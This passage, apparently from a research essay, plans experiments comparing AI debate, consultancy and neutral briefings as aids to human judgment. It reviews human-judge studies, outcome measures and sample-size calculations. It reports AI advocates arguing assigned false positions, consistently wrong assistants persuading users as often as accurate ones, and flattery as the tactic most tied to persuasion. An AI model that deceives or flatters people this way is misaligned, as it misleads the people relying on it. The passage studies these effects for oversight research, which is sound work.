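In 2026, Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each participant read about only one claim. Their ten topics included supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn.

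Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy is much less certain, because the study split its participants across five conditions of only about a hundred people each. A difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Another condition tested whether judges could use what they had learned from a debate about one claim to answer a question about a related claim on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the later figure was not significantly better than chance.

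An advocate picks facts that help win one argument, while a briefing can explain the subject more generally. Readers of a briefing might therefore do better than debate judges on the related claim, even if they do no better on the original one. A study that tested people only on the original claim would not detect this advantage.

Writing the briefing would be awkward, though, because many of these questions are not open to honest dispute. The debaters had to defend a general position as well as a specific one, so the debater on the wrong side might have to argue as if supersonic passenger aircraft had never flown. A truthful author could settle such a question in one sentence. Comparing that briefing with a debate would measure how much accuracy judges lose when one of their two informants argues for something false, and judges would almost certainly be more accurate with the briefing.

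To learn whether the contest itself helps, the researchers would need a text that presents both positions as the debaters did, without saying which one the evidence supports. Testing both this version and the truthful one would separate the two questions. The break-even rule for tilted briefings would also apply to the result for the truthful version.

Carro and colleagues found two other effects that a briefing might or might not share:

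- Confident judges were more often right after a debate. In a pool of judges from the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.
- Combining several judges' verdicts after a debate, with more weight for the confident ones, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing, since their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

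If briefing readers are as accurate as debate judges but, unlike them, are equally confident whether right or wrong, debate would still be more useful for real decisions, because the judges' confidence would show which verdicts to rely on. Since verdicts are easy to pool in practice, researchers should pool them in the same way for both groups before concluding that one procedure is better.

### What each study leaves out

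The table leaves out studies whose only new comparison was between debate and consultancy with AI judges. "Non-adversarial" here means that nobody argues against an opponent.

| Study | Non-adversarial condition | Judge | Result | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs, one AI explanation, or separate AI cases for both answers | 80 people | Two cases helped when the single explanation was wrong (56% against 35%) but did not beat the paragraphs | A debate with replies, and one merged text |
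| Recchia and colleagues | Chat with an AI, with or without arguments for both answers | 192 people | 73% with the arguments, 69% without, 75% for the AI alone | A debate with replies, and a neutral summary |
| Shi and colleagues | Search results in two columns, for and against | 40 people, 39 of them analysed | No significant difference in attention to opposing views or in change of opinion | A text by the same AI with the same arguments |
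| Jiang and colleagues | Double consultancy, or experts who cooperate | Weak AI models | 49.2% with debate, 57.0% with double consultancy, 62.1% with cooperation | Human judges, and a text that locates the disagreement without settling it |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 68 people | 70.1% with debate, 60.0% with consultancy | Any condition that shows both sides without a contest |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 507 people across five conditions, and AI models | People went from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy | Any condition that shows both sides without a contest |

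## Measuring the difference and planning the sample

Nobody knows the right answer on the road charge, so the researchers have to measure something other than correct verdicts, which could be counted in most of the studies in that table. They also need enough judges and policy questions to detect a difference that may be only a few points.

### Why more persuasion is not better judgment

Counting how many people change their minds is a poor way to compare the two formats, because bad advice can change minds as easily as good advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Some assistants were always right in the first four conversations and others were always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation,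 assistants with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21%. When participants weren't told the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of assistant were equally persuasive.

Someone reading about the road charge is in the second situation, because no one will tell them whether their verdict was right. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. A debate that shifted more people's views than a briefing did might have done so because it contained more flattery.

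A text can also help people without changing their verdict. If a supporter of the charge learns that the draft has no discount, and still supports the charge because the buses matter more to her, her opinion is better informed, but a count of changed minds would record this as a failure.

Researchers should still report how opinions moved, but they need other measures to decide which text did more good.

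### Seven measures and what each may favour

| Measure | Example for the road charge | Arm it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on related factual questions | "Would a student with a low income pay the full £5?" | Debate if the questions concern points the advocates fought over, the briefing if they range more widely |
| Knowledge | "Does the draft contain a discount?" | Usually the briefing, which repeats itself less and so has room for more facts |
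| Confidence against accuracy | "How sure are you of that answer, from 50% to 100%?" | The briefing, if only its readers see a statement of the weight of the evidence |
| Restating the opposing view | "Would most opponents of the charge accept that buses would run faster?" | Debate, because each advocate states a position outright |
| Stability | The same verdict with the cases in the other order, or a week later | The text that people took in least, since they keep the opinion they came with |
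| Division between groups | The gap in support between drivers and bus passengers | The briefing, if drivers and passengers each take one advocate for their own |
| Satisfaction | "Was the text fair, clear and worth your time?" | The livelier text, or the one that flatters its readers |

Knowledge questions test whether judges remember what they read, while related factual questions test whether they can use it. Neither text mentions the student, but a judge who understood that the draft has no discount can work out the answer. In 2026, Carro and colleagues similarly asked judges about a different claim on the topic they had just read about. Related factual questions are the best primary measure for a question of policy, because they have correct answers and reward understanding more than memory.

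Someone who has seen neither text should write these questions from the shared documents. If the briefing's author writes them, the questions will tend to cover whatever the briefing covers. Even good questions test only the factual basis of a verdict and leave out the dispute about values.

A study that measures confidence should also measure accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy group, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy did not improve. In the debate group, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, but accuracy improved. A researcher who had measured only confidence would have preferred consultancy. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so its numbers cannot be read as probabilities. If participants instead give a probability from 50% to 100%, researchers can compare it directly with accuracy, for example with the Brier score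 that Rahman and colleagues used.

The ability to restate an opposing view is harder to score. In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) tried one method with 63 people. Each participant read five viewpoints on animal hunting and answered questions about them in writing. The researchers then picked one of the five at random and asked whether its author was for, against or neutral on each of five concepts, such as hunters or outdoor activity. Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right.

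The researchers compared two ways of choosing which viewpoints to show. Participants got 44% of the labels right with one and 49% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did about as well on concepts where they disagreed with the author (51%) as on those where they agreed (56%). They did worst, at 35%, where either they or the author had been neutral.

That last result is a problem for a comparison with debate. Assigned advocates rarely take a neutral position, so debate judges may have easier labels to reconstruct. Both groups should therefore answer questions about the same viewpoint, taken from outside the debate and the briefing. For the road charge, researchers could ask real opponents whether they accept each of several statements, then ask judges to predict the most common answer to each. The measure still mixes understanding with memory, as Tarvirdians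 and colleagues acknowledge.

A stable verdict means little by itself, because someone who skipped the text will give the same answer a week later. But verdicts that depend on which case came first reveal a weakness, so the swapped-order check for briefings is worth running in every arm. In a debate, reversing the order also changes who speaks last.

The researchers should name one of the seven measures as the primary measure before they collect data. If the two arms were equal and the measures were independent, testing each at the usual 5% level would give a 30% chance of at least one false difference (1 − 0.95⁷).

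### DeliberationBench as an outside standard

Another approach is to test whether a text shifts people's views in the direction that careful deliberation would have shifted them. *DeliberationBench*, a benchmark by Hewitt and colleagues, does this for conversations with chatbots. It uses the results of deliberative polls as the standard, on the grounds that people who disagree about a policy may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to think about it.

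The 65 proposals covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of AI chatbots, and came from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, gave each a group of related proposals and recorded their opinions before and after a conversation with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, while the rest talked about travel to show how much opinions would change without that discussion. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade participants. Participants sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes.

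For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the conversations too. The association was statistically significant for proposals on chatbots (*p* = 0.01) and for those on other subjects (*p* = 0.02). Participants who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered.

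But the AI conversations did not detectably change the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which was 0.03 points wider afterward on a scale from 0 to 10. In the polls, the gap had shrunk by 0.31 points. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the AI conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

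A deliberative poll also puts opponents in a room together, which neither an AI debate nor a written briefing can do. That alone might keep both from narrowing the partisan gap.

Participants in the experiment also rated their conversations with the six models quite differently, even though the models had similar effects on opinions. They found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most counts. Using satisfaction to measure influence would therefore have greatly exaggerated the differences between the models.

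### Agreement with a poll and good reasoning

Agreement with a poll does not show that anyone reasoned well, because a chatbot could move people toward the poll's result by flattering them or repeating a popular slogan. The poll could also be wrong, for instance because its briefing left something out.

Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this. They write that AI models may change beliefs in very different ways than a deliberative poll does, and that no process is free of bias, since experts must choose what goes into a poll's briefing material. They claim only that, other things being equal, influence in the same direction as a fair process is preferable to influence in another direction. They advise examining large differences case by case, because a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. They also say that developers should not train models to match the polls.

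This reply is convincing, but it means the benchmark is more useful for spotting possible problems than for deciding whether the debate or the briefing is better. If a debate pushed people strongly the opposite way from a poll on the same proposal, the researchers should read the debate to find out why. A slightly closer match to the poll in one arm would be little evidence that the arm was better.

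Poll participants read a balanced briefing before they talked, so the briefing arm may match the polls more closely than the debate arm does because the polls also used one. The number of proposals also limits precision. If one arm's average shifts correlate at 0.4 with the polls' shifts, 65 independent proposals would give a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.59. These proposals are not independent, because they fall into only 12 topics. The benchmark could therefore distinguish two arms only if they differed greatly.

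### Using AI models in place of human judges

Because AI judges cost far less than people, a team might want to run the whole experiment on simulated residents. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models simulate changes in people's opinions. They recorded the opinions of 391 people in the United Kingdom on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after each person read three Reddit comments on the topic. Six AI models then simulated each participant, using the same comments, the person's initial opinion, and details of their background and personality.

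Five of the six models showed no systematic lean, but their errors for individuals were large, averaging between 0.64 and 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, leaned to one side and had the largest errors. The models chose neutral positions too often. They also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. When the researchers withheld people's real initial opinions and let the models guess them, all six failed to reproduce the final opinions. Adding demographic and personality details did not consistently help.

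The people and the models both ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and their rankings were essentially unrelated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. This is the most relevant result here because an experiment on debates and briefings compares how much different texts affect readers. The average could also look right by accident, since some errors on particular topics cancelled out when the researchers combined the three topics.

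People and AI judges have also reacted to debate in opposite ways. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a mistaken general belief about a topic went from 20% correct to 44% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold the same kind of mistaken belief, went from 13% to 8%. After consultancy, the people's accuracy fell from 38% to 34%, while the model's rose from 11% to 21%. The human groups had only 45 and 32 members, and neither group's change was statistically significant, but a team that had relied on the model would have expected debate to make people less accurate.

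AI judges can't replace residents in a study of what residents would decide, but they are useful before the experiment. Researchers can use them to check whether a factual question is ambiguous, whether both texts contain the answer, and whether the software works. If AI models will be the judges in practice, for example during training, they are also the right judges to test.

### How many judgments to collect

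Suppose judges answer 70% of the related factual questions correctly after a briefing and 75% after a debate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the number of judgments each arm needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as the study's power. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

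This formula assumes that every judgment is independent, which ten answers from the same person are not. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the usual correction, which works for people as well as for cows in a herd. With *b* judgments per person and a correlation of *ρ* between them, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*.

For ten judgments and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. Each arm then needs about 1,810 judgments, or 181 people.

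The correlation is a guess until a pilot study measures it, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations of this kind lie between 0.00 and 0.20. At 0.20 the multiplier is 2.8, and each arm needs 350 people. The correlation among answers to ten questions about a single text could easily be higher than the assumed 0.05, because a judge who skimmed the page may miss several of them.

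Published comparisons have been much smaller. Carro and colleagues had 80 people in the consultancy arm and 92 in the debate arm, and each gave one final verdict. With accuracy near 50%, the smallest difference that such a study can detect with 80% power is

2.8 × √(0.25/80 + 0.25/92) ≈ 0.21,

or 21 percentage points. If debate's true advantage over consultancy were the nine points they observed, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding it statistically significant. They had planned for what statisticians call a medium effect, which for two groups near 50% accuracy means a difference of about 25 points.

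Any advantage debate has over a briefing will probably be smaller than its advantage over consultancy. Debate and double consultancy differed by two points in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, and detecting a difference of that size would take about 7,150 independent judgments per arm.

### When no significant difference appears

A small study of debate and briefings will usually find no significant difference, whether or not one exists. Suppose 90 judges read each text and answer one question, and 72% are right after the debate and 70% after the briefing. The 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from −11 to 15 points. These results are compatible with a large benefit and with considerable harm, so it would be wrong to report that debate adds nothing.

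Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test for this situation. Researchers first fix a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then run two separate tests, of whether debate could be better than the briefing by more than the margin and whether it could be worse by more than the margin. If the data rule out both, they can call the two arms equivalent for practical purposes. In effect, the 90% interval for the difference must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

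With a margin of five points, accuracy of 70% in both arms and no true difference between them, an 80% chance of passing the test takes

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (2 × 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,440

judgments per arm. With the same correction for ten judgments per person, this becomes about 2,090, or 209 people. If debate is really two points better, the study needs roughly twice as many, because the true difference is then closer to the edge of the margin.

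In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) bases the margin on the smallest effect that researchers consider worthwhile. A council would therefore ask how much better informed a debate would have to leave residents to justify its extra cost. Five points is only an example. With that margin, the two-point gap in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment would count as negligible, which may suit a council sending one leaflet but not an AI developer who will use the procedure on millions of questions. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the results pass the test.

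### Policy questions are a sample too

Recruiting more judges does little to show whether a result holds for other policy questions. An experiment with 10,000 judges on the road charge alone could establish precisely that one debate beat one briefing. On the next question, the advocates might argue worse or the briefing's author might write better.

Researchers in other fields have long made this mistake. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few brain researchers would compare two groups of five people, yet many make essentially the same error with the pictures or words they show. Items in an experiment, like participants, are a source of random variation. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts by AI judges, but all of them concerned the same 100 claims.

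Suppose the true advantage of debate averages five percentage points but varies between policy questions with a standard deviation of ten, so that the briefing is better on roughly three questions in ten. This assumption is plausible because the gap between double consultancy and debate in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also varied widely between sets of questions. If every arm covers the same *k* policy questions, this variation adds 10²/*k* to the variance of the result, in squared percentage points. The table shows how many people each arm then needs, with ten judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05.

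| Policy questions | People per arm to detect a five-point difference | People per arm to show equivalence within five points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 40 | About 840 | About 1,450 |
| 65 | About 350 | About 440 |
| 100 | About 260 | About 320 |
| 200 | About 215 | About 250 |

The last column assumes the same variation around an average difference of zero. Going from 40 policy questions to 65 cuts the required sample by about 490 people per arm in the second column and about 1,000 in the third. More questions also mean more briefings to write and check, so the cheapest combination depends on what each briefing costs. A council that wants results only for its own road charge can use the earlier figures of 181 and 209, but its conclusion will then apply only to that charge and those texts.

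Formulas like these become unreliable when people and questions both vary. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) note that most power formulas do not cover studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. The alternative is to run a pilot, fit a statistical model that includes both kinds of variation, and use it to simulate the full experiment many times at different sizes. For example, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a model to a pilot with 57 people, simulated studies with between 100 and 500 participants, and found that 300 would give more than 80% power.

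The plan below gives each judge only one text, because reading one could affect how they read the next, which is the drawback of the New Haven design. Having each judge read several debates and several briefings would need fewer judges, because each person's general ability would affect both arms equally.

### A one-page plan

| Part of the study | Plan |
|---|---|
| Arms | Full debate, double consultancy and a balanced briefing, by the same model from the same documents, matched for length and reading time |
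| Policy questions | 65, the same in every arm |
| Judges | About 440 people per arm, or 1,320 in all. Each reads one text about one policy question |
| Primary measure | The share of ten related factual questions that each judge answers correctly |
| Main comparison | Debate minus briefing |
| Margin | Five percentage points in either direction |
| Other measures | Confidence in each answer, prediction of opponents' views, opinion before and after, satisfaction |
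| Before the main study | Run a pilot with about 60 people, use it to check the assumed correlation and variation, adjust the numbers, and publish the plan |

If the assumptions hold, the main comparison will have a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points and a 90% interval of about ±2.8 points. The next table uses the 95% interval to check for a difference and the 90% interval to check for equivalence.

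| Example result | Interval | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate leads by 9 points | 95%: 5.6 to 12.4 | Debate is better by enough to matter. Use it if the budget allows |
| Debate leads by 4 points | 95%: 0.6 to 7.4 | Debate is better, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| Debate leads by 2.5 points | 90%: −0.3 to 5.3 | Inconclusive. The study shows neither a difference nor equivalence, and needs more judges or more policy questions |
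| Debate leads by 1 point | 90%: −1.8 to 3.8 | The two are equivalent within the margin. Use whichever is cheaper, usually the briefing |
| Briefing leads by 4 points | 95%: −7.4 to −0.6 | The briefing is better, and there is no reason on this measure to pay for a debate |

In a larger study, an interval could exclude zero and still lie inside the margin. Debate would then have a real advantage that is too small to matter.

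If debate outscores the briefing, the researchers should next compare both with double consultancy. Suppose debate scores 79% and the briefing 70%. If double consultancy also scores about 79%, the gain comes from having separate advocates, and the exchange between them is unnecessary. If it scores about 70%, the gain comes from the exchange. A score in between would suggest that both contribute, though the study is too small to measure precisely how much each adds.
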